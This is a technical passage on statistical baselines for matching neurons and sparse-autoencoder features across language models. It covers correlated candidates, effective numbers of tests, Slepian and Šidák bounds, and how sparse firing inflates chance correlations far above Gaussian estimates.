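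The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately and then averaged the shares, while the earlier paper averaged each neuron's excess over four models before applying the threshold. A neuron with excesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 fails the earlier test because its average is 0.475, but it passes in two of the four separate comparisons.

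More than 80% of the neurons above the threshold at one checkpoint were still above it at the next. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a neuron's behaviour changes gradually within a training run, so the two scores are not independent. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others. That result is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it needs replication.

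### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Dictionary features provide a more direct test of whether units can differ while their subspace stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares dictionaries trained on the same activations from the same network, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. The unstable features almost never reappear in other runs at a cosine of 0.7, but two results support the finding that they occupy largely the same subspace each time.

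For each run, the researchers found the directions that account for most of the variation among the unstable features' decoder vectors. One run's leading directions described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own leading directions did. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was roughly 0.7 both on the run it was trained on and on other runs.

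This resembles the random-direction null, although it concerns two dictionaries for one network rather than two networks. It also means that a low best-match score does not show that the second dictionary lacks the relevant information, since the second autoencoder may have divided the same region into different directions.

The paper measures the size of these regions by their effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. For a set of vectors whose covariance has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the singular values are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the effective rank is 4.8, while the participation ratio is 3.2. The effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio. The earlier chance maximum of 0.18 to 0.19 for unstable features used their effective rank as the number of dimensions, so it is probably somewhat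 too low.

To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of these features lay in a plane, and the other 80 pointed in general directions. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

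Random directions within the plane cannot fully explain this result. A cosine of 0.7 requires an angle of less than 46 degrees, and at least one of 20 random directions in a plane falls that close to a given target 99.7% of the time. If the learned features were random directions in the plane, nearly all would count as reappearing, so either the features extend well outside the plane or only a few lie in it. Confining units to a smaller subspace makes chance matches more common, so low reappearance rates require a shared subspace with many dimensions. The unstable features of the GPT-2 dictionaries have an effective rank of about 450 to 500, which meets this condition.

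As a control, the same paper trained dictionaries with different seeds on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though the dictionaries were all trained on the same activations. Sharing activations is therefore not enough to produce frequent matches at a threshold of 0.7, and the stable features of the trained model reflect something the network learned.

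As the autoencoders' training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The paper presents one demonstrated mechanism for this instability, in which autoencoders learn different directions within a shared subspace, but does not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

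## Correlated candidates and the effective number of candidates

The formulas so far assume that each candidate is an independent chance to match the target, but real candidates are correlated. A wide dictionary may contain dozens of features for related words, and neurons in adjacent layers may respond to the same inputs. If a dictionary listed every feature twice, the duplicates would double $M$ without changing any best-match score.

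### From correlated activations to correlated scores

Let the points $t$ and $c_j$ on the unit sphere in $n-1$ dimensions represent the target and candidate $j$, so that their correlation is $r_j=c_j\cdot t$. Here it is easier to fix the candidates and let the target vary, which reverses the approach of earlier sections.

Under the sampling null, with roughly normal target activations, $t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere on the sphere. Its coordinates are then uncorrelated, each with variance $1/(n-1)$, which gives

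$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j}{n-1}=\frac{R_{ij}}{n-1}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activations of candidates $i$ and $j$. Two candidates whose activations correlate at 0.8 therefore have chance scores that also correlate at 0.8. For large $n$, the standardised scores $\sqrt{n-1}\,r_j$ are close to jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix $R$. A researcher can compute $R$ from the second network alone.

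The simplest case is an equal correlation $\rho\ge 0$ between every pair of candidates. We can then write each standardised score as

$$X_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_j$$

with independent standard normal variables $W,\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_M$. All candidates share the term $W$, so it moves every score by the same amount and has no influence on which one is largest:

$$\max_j X_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_j\varepsilon_j$$

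Since the shared term $W$ has mean zero, the expected maximum is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent candidates. With 1,000 candidates and $\rho=0.5$, it falls from 3.24 to 2.29. The shared term also raises the maximum's standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.75.

The factor applies only to signed scores. With absolute values, a large shared term raises the maximum whether it is positive or negative, so the expected maximum falls less, from 3.44 to 2.87.

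### Bounds for unequal correlations

Slepian's inequality, from 1962, extends this result to unequal correlations. *A Sharp Lower-tail Bound for Gaussian Maxima with Application to Bootstrap Methods* (2018) states it for two jointly normal vectors $X$ and $X'$ whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. If $R_{ij}\le R'_{ij}$ for every pair, then for every $t$

$$P(\max_j X_j\le t)\le P(\max_j X'_j\le t)$$

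So higher correlations make the maximum less likely to exceed any given level. Comparing $R$ with a matrix of equal correlations gives practical bounds on the expected maximum. The same paper traces this idea to Berman. If every correlation between candidates lies between 0 and $\rho_0$, the expected maximum is between $\sqrt{1-\rho_0}$ times the independent value and the independent value itself. With $\rho_0=0.2$, dependence can lower the expected chance maximum by at most 11%.

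The upper limit requires that no correlation is negative, and some pairs of units do have negative correlations. For absolute scores, an inequality that Šidák proved in 1967 removes this condition. If the scores are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then for any correlation matrix

$$P(\max_j|X_j|\le t)\ \ge\ \prod_{j=1}^{M}P(|X_j|\le t)$$

The right-hand side is the probability for independent candidates. A significance threshold calculated by assuming independence is therefore never too low for absolute scores, however the candidates depend on one another.

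Negative correlations can raise the expected maximum of signed scores above its value for independent candidates, but the increase is negligible when there are many candidates. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, proves that for any correlation matrix of $M$ candidates, the expected maximum is at most $\sqrt{M/(M-1)}$ times the independent value. The proof has been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With two candidates the factor is $\sqrt2$, which occurs when one score is the exact negative of the other. With 1,000 candidates it is 1.0005.

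Under the sampling null, then, ignoring dependence among the candidates either makes a baseline too strict or has no effect. Chance levels are still higher for units that share a few dimensions, because in that case the target lies in the same dimensions as the candidates, whereas under the sampling null it is unrelated to all of them.

### When weak dependence leaves the Gumbel limit unchanged

Berman studied stationary normal sequences, in which the correlation between two variables depends only on how far apart they are. Let $r_h$ be the correlation between variables $h$ places apart. As *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018) explains, the maximum has the same Gumbel limit as for independent variables, with the same constants $a_M$ and $b_M$, if

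$$r_h\ln h\to 0$$

Even if neighbouring variables correlate at 0.9, the maximum has the same Gumbel limit and constants as for independent variables, provided that the correlation between variables $h$ positions apart falls faster than $1/\ln h$. If it falls more slowly, the constants change and the limit may no longer be Gumbel. *Extremal independence in discrete random systems* (2021) describes this decay condition as "necessary and sufficient in some sense".

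The equal-correlation case shows where the logarithm comes from. For small $\rho$, the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ lowers the maximum by about $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sqrt{2\ln M}$, which is $\rho\ln M$ in units of the Gumbel scale $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. The shared term $\sqrt\rho\,W$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\rho\ln M}$ in the same units. The shift and the shared term both vanish only if $\rho\ln M$ tends to zero. If $\rho\ln M$ tends to a positive constant $g$, the rescaled maximum converges to a Gumbel variable plus $\sqrt{2g}\,W-g$, which has a wider distribution than the Gumbel variable alone.

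Berman's condition does not apply directly to the units of a network, because they have no natural order. But it suggests comparing the typical correlation between candidates with $1/\ln M$, which is 0.096 for 32,768 candidates. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.1, that is large enough to change the limiting distribution, although it lowers the expected maximum by only 5%. A correlation of 0.01 lowers it by 0.5%.

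A rough estimate of the chance maximum does not even require Berman's condition. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* notes that a much weaker condition is enough for the ratio of the maximum to $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ to approach 1.

### Candidates that span few dimensions

Candidates can also be dependent because their activations have limited rank. Suppose the centred activation vectors of all $M$ candidates lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, with $k<n-1$. No candidate can correlate with the target more strongly than the candidates' best linear combination does. This upper bound is the multiple correlation, which equals the length of the target's projection onto the subspace.

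If the first $k$ coordinate axes span the subspace, the squared multiple correlation is $t_1^2+\dots+t_k^2$. Each term averages $1/(n-1)$, so

$$E\Bigl[\max_j r_j^2\Bigr]\ \le\ \frac{k}{n-1}$$

The limit holds for any number of candidates. With 10,000 inputs and candidates that span 100 dimensions, the average chance maximum cannot exceed 0.10, even for a dictionary of a billion features.

When the candidates span $k$ dimensions, the rank limit on the standardised scale is $\sqrt k$. The expected maximum of 32,768 independent candidates is 4.13, so the rank limit is lower only when $k$ is 17 or less. In five dimensions the limit is 2.24, little more than half the independent value. In 100 dimensions it is 10, and it would take more than $10^{35}$ random candidates to come within 10% of it.

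Below this limit, the maximum depends on how many distinct directions the candidates occupy. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) treats a related problem in regression, where an analyst may test any coefficient in any submodel. For predictors of rank $d$, the multiplier that corrects for this search grows like $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ when the predictors are orthogonal, but can reach a large fraction of $\sqrt d$ for other designs. At $d=100$, $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ is about 3.0 and $\sqrt d$ is 10.

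### Formulas for an effective number

A natural way to account for dependence is to replace $M$ with an effective number of candidates, the number of independent candidates that would give the same chance maximum. Geneticists have long used such numbers when testing hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome for association with a disease. These tests are correlated because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

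Nyholt (2004), in *A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium*, proposed estimating the effective number from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ of the correlation matrix, as a faster alternative to permutation tests:

$$M_{\text{N}}=1+(M-1)\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{M}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)$ is the sample variance of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to $M$, and their squares sum to the sum of all squared entries of $R$. Substituting these gives an equivalent formula that needs no eigenvalues:

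$$M_{\text{N}}=M-(M-1)\,\overline{r^2}$$

Here $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean squared correlation between different candidates. A typical correlation of 0.1 therefore lowers the count by only 1%.

Li and Ji (2005) proposed a sum over eigenvalues, in which each eigenvalue of 1 or more counts as one candidate plus its fractional part, and a smaller one counts as its own value:

$$M_{\text{LJ}}=\sum_i f(\lambda_i),\qquad f(x)=\mathbf 1\{x\ge1\}+x-\lfloor x\rfloor$$

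Galwey (2009) used the square roots of the eigenvalues:

$$M_{\text{G}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

This resembles the participation ratio that defines the effective dimension of shared activations, with $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ in place of $\lambda_i$.

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, point out that all three formulas give $M$ for uncorrelated tests and 1 for identical ones, but differ in between. Matching these two values is a weak test of a formula, because many other functions of the eigenvalues would also match them.

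### Equal eigenvalues, different maxima

Two artificial sets of 32,000 candidates provide a harder test of the formulas. Both sets span 100 dimensions, in which the activations have equal variance. The copied set repeats each of 100 orthogonal directions 320 times, and the random set contains 32,000 independent random directions.

The copied set has 100 eigenvalues of exactly 320, while the random set has 100 between roughly 285 and 357. The other 31,900 eigenvalues in each set are zero.

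The copied set has only 100 different scores, so its expected standardised maximum is 2.51, the same as for 100 independent standard normal variables. In the random set, each standardised score is the dot product of one of the 32,000 unit vectors with the same standard normal vector in 100 dimensions. The expected maximum is that vector's average length, 9.975, multiplied by the expected largest cosine between it and the 32,000 random directions, 0.398. The result, 3.97, is also the expected maximum of about 17,000 independent standard normal variables.

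| | Copied set | Random set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standardised maximum | 2.51 | 3.97 |
| Independent candidates with the same expected maximum | 100 | about 17,000 |
| Nyholt's formula | 31,681 | 31,680 |
| Li and Ji's formula | 100 | about 150 |
| Galwey's formula | 100 | 99.9 |

The true effective numbers differ by a factor of about 170, but none of the formulas separates the sets by more than a factor of 1.5. Nyholt's is too high for both, slightly less than twofold for the random set and more than 300-fold for the copied one. The other two are correct for the copied set and more than 100 times too low for the random one. (Li and Ji's formula is also numerically fragile. If rounding error turns an eigenvalue of 320 into 319.9999, it counts as almost 2, so software could return up to 200 for the copied set.)

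Underestimating the effective number of candidates does more harm than overestimating it, because it produces false matches. An effective number of 100 would give a threshold of 3.28, the 95th percentile of the standardised maximum for 100 independent candidates. About 98% of unrelated targets in the random set would exceed that threshold.

No other function of the eigenvalues could solve the problem, because the two sets have almost the same eigenvalues but very different maxima. The eigenvalues describe how the candidates' total variance is divided among dimensions, but not whether the candidates coincide or are spread out. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) shows that the maximum depends on the distances between candidates, using Slepian's inequality and the related Sudakov–Fernique inequality. Of two jointly normal vectors, the one with larger distances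 between its entries has the larger expected maximum. The squared distance between two standardised scores is $2(1-R_{ij})$. It is zero between copies, but in the random set it is typically about 1.2 even between a candidate and its nearest neighbour.

Earlier sections counted random directions as fully independent candidates, which is correct when using the exact distribution of a cosine. The smaller count of 17,000 is needed only with normal tails, because the number of candidates then has to account for the limited dimension.

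### The effective number depends on the quantile

Even for one fixed set of candidates, the effective number is not a single value. At a threshold $t$, the number of independent candidates that gives the correct probability is

$$M_{\text{eff}}(t)=\frac{\ln P(\max_j X_j\le t)}{\ln\Phi(t)}$$

and this usually increases with $t$. The table shows the effect for 1,000 candidates with equal correlations. The fourth column matches the expected maximum and the last column matches the 95th percentile.

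| Correlation between candidates | Expected maximum | 95th percentile | Effective number, from the mean | Effective number, from the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.88 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 3.86 | 570 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 3.53 | 56 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 2.94 | 8 | 32 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of candidates is 56 for the mean of the maximum, 250 for its 95th percentile and about 400 for its 99th. Nyholt's formula gives 750, Galwey's 531 and Li and Ji's 501. Using Galwey's number would overestimate the mean by a third but the 95th percentile by only 6%.

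The effective number rises with the threshold because correlated candidates are less likely to exceed a high threshold together than a low one. Suppose two standardised scores correlate at 0.5. If the first equals 2, the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so it exceeds 2 about 12% of the time. If the first equals 4, the second has a mean of 2 and exceeds 4 only 1% of the time. At high thresholds, almost every exceedance is therefore a separate event, and the effective number approaches the actual $M$. Exact copies are the exception because they always exceed a threshold together, so the effective number for the copied set is 100 at every threshold. For the random set, it rises from 17,000 for the mean to about 28,000 for the 95th percentile.

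Particle physicists have an explicit formula for this dependence. When they search for a new particle of unknown mass, they scan a range of masses for an excess of events, and the results at neighbouring masses are correlated. The trial factor is the probability of a chance excess anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one fixed mass. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) derives the approximation

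$$\text{trial factor}\approx 1+\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\mathcal N\,Z$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the effective number of independent regions and $Z$ is the threshold in standard deviations. With $\mathcal N=10$, the trial factor is 39 at three standard deviations and 64 at five. It grows with the threshold because higher chance peaks are also narrower, which leaves room for more separate ones in the same range.

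*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also emphasises that the trial factor depends on the observed significance. It finds that in a typical search of this kind, an excess needs about four standard deviations at its own mass to count as three overall, which corresponds to a trial factor of about 40.

Researchers should therefore choose an effective number that matches the part of the distribution they will use. They should match the mean when correcting an average best-match score and the 95th percentile when setting a 5% threshold.

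### Why moderate dependence often matters little

The chance maximum depends on the logarithm of the effective number, so a large error in the effective number may cause only a small error in the maximum. The genetic study *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory* tested 6,538,591 genetic variants against each of 1,000 simulated traits that had no genetic cause, and recorded the smallest p-value for each trait. The smallest of $M$ independent p-values follows a beta distribution that depends on $M$, and fitting this distribution to the recorded p-values gave 947,109 effective tests. That is about 85% fewer than the number of variants, but it lowers the expected largest absolute score by only 7%.

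A single effective number also fitted the whole distribution of those smallest p-values well, although the effective number generally depends on the quantile. This is plausible if most of the dependence among candidates came from near-copies. The study attributes much of the reduction from the actual to the effective number to its participants' descent from a small number of founders.

In their work on spurious discoveries, Fan and colleagues simulated a target and 1,000 candidates unrelated to it to examine the effect of correlation among the candidates. In one version all the candidates were independent, and in the other 500 correlated with one another at 0.8 while the rest were independent. They ran both versions with 50, 100 and 200 observations, and let the search combine 1, 2, 5 or 10 candidates. They concluded that the dependence of the largest correlation on the candidates' covariance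 "does not seem very strong".

For searches that choose a single candidate, the logarithm explains this result. Even if the 500 correlated candidates contributed nothing, the search would still have 500 independent ones, and halving $M$ has little effect. With 100 observations, the expected largest absolute correlation would fall from 0.34 to 0.32. Including the correlated block recovers very little of this loss. Its scores share the term $\sqrt{0.8}\,W$, so the block rarely supplies the maximum unless $W$ is beyond about two standard deviations. Adding the 500 correlated candidates raises the expected maximum about as much as adding 40 independent ones.

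The simulation is reassuring only when many candidates remain nearly independent. If all 1,000 candidates correlated with one another at 0.8, the expected largest absolute correlation would fall by more than a third. Fan and colleagues use the independent-candidate limit only when correlations among candidates are weak, and recommend a bootstrap that preserves those correlations when they are strong.

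Correlated candidates can be a bigger problem when the target does have a counterpart. In another simulation, Fan and colleagues generated a response from four of 400 variables and selected predictors with the lasso, a regression method that keeps only some of the variables. They counted how often the fitted model failed to beat the 95th percentile of the best chance fit with the same number of predictors. With 160 observations, this happened in 2.5% of simulations when the 400 variables spanned 360 dimensions and in 19.5% when they spanned 120. With 100 observations, the corresponding failure rates were 40% and 69.5%.

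In feature matching, a near-duplicate of the true counterpart is more likely to outscore it than any unrelated unit is. Suppose a target and its counterpart have a true correlation of 0.5, and another candidate correlates at 0.9 with the counterpart but is otherwise unrelated to the target. The near-duplicate's true correlation with the target is then 0.45. On 100 inputs, it scores higher than the counterpart about 10% of the time, whereas the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates does so 2% of the time. When the near-duplicate scores higher, the best-match score hardly changes, but the researcher picks the wrong unit.

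## Sparse activations and the failure of the Gaussian approximation

The formulas so far for the sampling null either assume that a chance correlation is close to normal or use its exact distribution for normal activations. The activations of dictionary features are usually far from normal. A feature may be zero on all but a few of a million tokens, and the maximum correlation it reaches by chance can be more than 20 times what the Gaussian formula gives.

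### Why the central limit theorem is not enough

If we standardise two activation vectors to mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is an average of products:

$$r=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_tv_t$$

By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt n\,r$ approaches a normal variable as $n$ grows. But the theorem limits the absolute error in a probability, while the chance maximum depends on very small probabilities. With 32,768 candidates, we need the level that one candidate exceeds with probability about 0.00003. For products of normal activations on a million tokens, the Berry–Esseen bound on this error is about 0.001. An error of that size would hardly matter near the centre of the distribution, but it is 40 times the tail probability we need.

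The actual error in the tail depends mainly on skewness. Anderson, Coles and Hüsler (1997), in *Maxima of Poisson-like variables and related triangular arrays*, use a theorem by Cramér for this. If $\gamma$ is the skewness of $r$ and $x$ is a threshold in standard deviations, the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma x^3}{6}\right)$$

as long as $\gamma x$ is small. Products of independent normal activations have no skewness. Sparse, non-negative activations produce products that are almost always near zero and occasionally very large, so $\gamma$ is positive. Because it is multiplied by $x^3$, a skewness that is harmless at one standard deviation can matter a great deal at four.

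### Ten firings in a million tokens

Suppose a target is 1 on ten of a million tokens and 0 on the rest. Each of 32,768 candidates also fires on ten tokens, chosen independently and at random. If the target and a candidate fire on $a$ and $b$ tokens and share $K$ of them, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{K-ab/n}{\sqrt{ab(1-a/n)(1-b/n)}}\approx\frac{K-ab/n}{\sqrt{ab}}$$

The overlap $K$ has a hypergeometric distribution, which is close to a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda=ab/n$. Here $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so each candidate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a token with the target. Among 32,768 candidates, about 3.3 do so on average, and the probability that at least one does is 96%. A single shared token gives a correlation of 0.1. Only about one search in 7,500 finds a candidate that shares two tokens with the target.

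The best-match score is therefore almost always 0.1, although no candidate is related to the target. The Gaussian formula gives 0.004, even though it uses the correct variance. When tokens are assigned at random, the variance of $r$ is exactly $1/(n-1)$ for any activations, sparse or not. But in the sparse case, nearly all of this variance comes from rare overlaps, each of which puts $r$ 100 standard deviations above zero. An overlap has a probability of about $10^{-4}$, whereas a normal variable exceeds 100 standard deviations with a probability of about $10^{-2174}$.

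The table shows what happens when the target and all candidates fire more often. The last column gives the share of unrelated targets that score above 0.0047, the threshold that only 5% should exceed under the Gaussian formula.

| Tokens on which each unit fires | Mean overlap $\lambda$ | Typical largest overlap | Chance maximum | Ratio to the Gaussian value | Unrelated targets above the 5% threshold |
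|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.096 | 23 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.018 | 4.3 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 0.0063 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 143 | 0.0044 | 1.06 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,374 | 0.0042 | 1.005 | 6% |

The Gaussian approximation estimates the mean maximum correlation well once each unit fires on about 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the total. Its 5% threshold is still too low, because small errors in the level of the maximum cause large errors in the tail probability.

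Anderson and colleagues studied this transition to model extreme counts of background gamma radiation at British monitoring stations. They proved that the maximum of $M$ Poisson variables has a Gumbel limit with the usual normal constants if the mean $\lambda$ grows faster than $(\ln M)^3$. For 32,768 candidates, $(\ln M)^3$ is about 1,100, which corresponds to firing on 3.4% of the million tokens.

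With a correction for skewness, $\lambda$ only needs to grow faster than $(\ln M)^2$, and further corrections bring the exponent closer to 1. The skewness correction raises the centring constant by $\ln M/(3\sqrt\lambda)$ standard deviations. At $\lambda=100$ this is 0.35, while the mean actually increases by about 0.25. In the rows with $\lambda$ of 1 or less, no such correction helps, and using the distribution of the overlap directly is better.

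### Moment conditions for the Gumbel law

The proofs of the Gumbel law for coherence must also rule out correlations that depend on a few very large products. They do so by limiting the tails of the matrix entries, usually by requiring a finite moment of order $q$ (the mean of $|x|^q$).

Jiang's original theorem, in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices* (2004), requires a finite moment of some order above 30. This number comes from the method of proof, which uses a bound to show that two correlations with a column in common rarely exceed the threshold together. When the sum of products has to exceed $a\sqrt{n\ln n}$, the bound requires a finite moment of order above $(a^2+1)(a^2+2)$. For the coherence, $a=2$, so the order must be above $5\times 6=30$.

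Later authors reduced this to about six moments, as Li, Qi and Rosalsky (2010), in *On Jiang's asymptotic distribution of the largest entry of a sample*, recount. Zhou showed that a finite sixth moment is enough. Liu, Lin and Shao obtained a slightly weaker condition:

$$n^3\,P\bigl(|X_1X_2|\ge\sqrt{n\ln n}\bigr)\to 0$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two independent entries. This condition has a simple interpretation. With about as many columns as rows, there are on the order of $n^2$ pairs of columns and $n$ products in each, so on the order of $n^3$ products in total. A single product of size $\sqrt{n\ln n}$ can bring a correlation up to the level of the expected maximum, and the condition ensures that such products almost never occur.

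Li, Qi and Rosalsky found a condition for the Gumbel law that is necessary and sufficient when the entries have finite variance. It implies that all moments of order below six are finite, so the requirement of about six moments cannot be relaxed much. They also proved that the Gumbel law holds if and only if $L\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ converges to 2, where $L$ is the coherence. Tails too heavy for the Gumbel law therefore also invalidate the simple estimate $L \approx 2\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

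These results assume that the numbers of rows and columns are comparable. Cai and Jiang extend them to many more columns than rows by assuming that the mean of $\exp(t_0|x|^\alpha)$ is finite for some $t_0>0$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The law then holds if the logarithm of the number of columns grows more slowly than $n^{\alpha/(4+\alpha)}$, so lighter tails, which permit a larger $\alpha$, allow a search over more columns.

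A binary unit satisfies all these conditions, because a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has finite moments of every order. But the theorems are of little use for the example, because they keep the distribution of the entries fixed as $n$ grows. A unit with a fixed firing rate fires on more tokens as $n$ increases, so the distribution of its overlaps eventually becomes close to normal. At ten firings, the distribution is still far from normal. The sixth moment of the standardised unit is about $10^{10}$, compared with 15 for a normal variable.

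The same counting argument shows why the Gaussian formula fails here. Comparing one target with $M$ candidates gives $nM$ products. In the example, a shared token contributes a standardised product of about 100,000, whereas $\sqrt{n\ln M}$ is only about 3,200. The expected number of products above $\sqrt{n\ln M}$ is 3.3, but it should be close to zero for the formula to hold.

Real features also vary in how strongly they fire. If the same token accounts for 64% of a target's squared activation and 64% of a candidate's, that token alone gives a correlation of about 0.64. A unit that fires on thousands of tokens can therefore behave like one that fires on far fewer. Some of the neurons with strong matches in GPT-2, whose pre-activations have high kurtosis, may be of this kind.

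### Why the maximum of counts has no smooth limit

The Gumbel limit requires thresholds at which the expected number of exceedances changes smoothly, which isn't always possible because overlaps are whole numbers. In the example with ten firings, the expected number of candidates with at least one shared token is 3.3 and the expected number with at least two is about 0.0001, and no threshold gives a value between them.

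In 1970, Anderson found the exact condition under which the maximum of $M$ independent integer-valued variables settles on two adjacent integers. As Sethuraman (2003), in *A clustering law for some discrete order statistics*, states the theorem, this happens if and only if

$$\frac{1-F(m+1)}{1-F(m)}\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty$$

where $F$ has no upper limit. The Poisson distribution satisfies the condition because its tail falls by an ever larger factor from one integer to the next. (An actual overlap cannot exceed the number of firings, but this limit is irrelevant when the largest overlap is far below it.)

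The probabilities of the two integers do not converge either. Ottolini (2020), in *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes*, shows that as $M$ grows, the probability moves gradually from the lower integer to the upper one, which then becomes the lower integer of the next pair, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the tail instead falls by a constant factor at each step, as in a geometric distribution, the maximum spreads over many integers but still has no limiting distribution.

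The chance maximum therefore rises in steps as candidates are added. With ten firings per unit and anywhere from 50,000 to 10 million candidates, it is 0.1 in at least 95% of searches. The maximum grows logarithmically, as in the Gaussian formula, only when the steps are small compared with its spread.

For Poisson counts, Briggs, Song and Prellberg (2009), in *A note on the distribution of the maximum of a set*, give the exact distribution as a power of an incomplete gamma function, along with an approximation for the most likely maximum:

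$$x_1=x_0+\frac{\ln\lambda-\lambda-\tfrac12\ln 2\pi-\tfrac32\ln x_0}{\ln x_0-\ln\lambda},\qquad x_0=\frac{\ln M}{W\!\left(\ln M/(e\lambda)\right)}$$

Here $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. In their numerical tests, with $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5, the formula's error was less than 1. For $\lambda=1$ and 32,768 candidates, it gives 6.4, and the most likely largest overlap is 7. An older estimate by Kimber, $\ln M/\ln\ln M$, gives 4.4.

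Discrete counts also produce ties. When the maximum concentrates on two integers, Ottolini finds that the probability of a unique maximum oscillates between 0 and $1/e$, so for large $M$ a tie is always more likely than a unique maximum. In the example with ten firings, at least two candidates tie for the maximum at a correlation of 0.1 in 84% of searches. Software that returns the first maximum it finds would pick whichever of them comes first in the dictionary. Differences in activation strength would break most of these ties, but the top candidate would still be a chance match.

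### How the chance level depends on firing rate

When overlaps of more than one token are negligible, the chance maximum for a target with $a$ firings and candidates with $b$ firings each is about

$$\frac{1-e^{-Mab/n}}{\sqrt{ab}}$$

A single shared token raises the correlation between two units more when they fire rarely, but rare units are less likely to share one. For a million tokens and 32,768 candidates, the expected maximum correlation peaks at 0.115, when each unit fires on about six tokens. When each unit fires on only two, the expected maximum is lower, but 12% of unrelated targets have a best match of 0.5.

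At its peak, the expression equals about $0.64\sqrt{M/n}$, so it grows with the square root of $M$ instead of the square root of its logarithm. It cannot be much worse than this for any activations. The largest squared correlation is at most the sum of all $M$ squared correlations, each of which averages $1/(n-1)$ when tokens are assigned at random. It follows that

$$E\bigl[\max_j|r_j|\bigr]\le\sqrt{\frac{M}{n-1}}$$

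whatever the firing rates and however the candidates depend on one another. Bricken and colleagues searched 4,096 candidates on 41 million tokens, which limits the chance maximum to 0.01 if the tokens are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues searched about 590,000 Mamba features on a million tokens, for which the bound is 0.77 and so rules out almost nothing. For units that fire on two random tokens, the chance maximum in a search of that size would be 0.45. For units that fire on ten, it would be only 0.10, so rare firing could explain much of their mean score of 0.74 only if most features fired on just a few tokens.

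A real dictionary contains both rare and common features. Suppose half of the 32,768 candidates fire on ten of the million tokens and the other half fire on 10,000. The chance maximum is 0.082 for a target that fires on ten tokens and about 0.009 for one that fires on 10,000. A single threshold of 0.05 would accept a match for 81% of the rare targets that have no counterpart, and for practically none of the common ones. It would also reject a match for a common target at a correlation of 0.04, which is far above the chance level for that target.

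Each target therefore needs a chance level that reflects its own firing rate and those of the candidates. For independent binary candidates, the exact distribution is a product of hypergeometric probabilities:

$$P(\text{score}\le t)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}P\!\left(K_j\le\frac{ab_j}{n}+t\sqrt{ab_j\Bigl(1-\frac an\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac{b_j}{n}\Bigr)}\right)$$

where candidate $j$ fires on $b_j$ tokens. More text also helps rare units more than common ones: with 100 million tokens, a unit that fired on ten tokens would fire on about 1,000, and its chance maximum would fall from 0.096 to 0.002.

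A high threshold such as 0.7 avoids most of this problem if firings are scattered at random, because two units with ten firings each would practically never share seven of them by chance. But features often fire several times in one passage. In the extreme case, each unit fires on a single run of ten consecutive tokens at a random position. The mean overlap is still 0.0001 tokens, but runs that overlap share 5.3 tokens on average. At least one of the 32,768 candidates then overlaps the target in 46% of searches, and 20% of unrelated targets have a best match of 0.7 or more. A threshold of 0.7 may therefore accept many chance matches between features that fire in bursts.

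## Estimating the chance maximum by permutation and bootstrap

The formulas so far require the distribution of a chance correlation and some account of how the candidates depend on one another. If neither is available, a researcher can generate chance maxima from the data. Shuffling the order of one network's inputs breaks their pairing with the other network's inputs, so any match the search then finds is due to chance.

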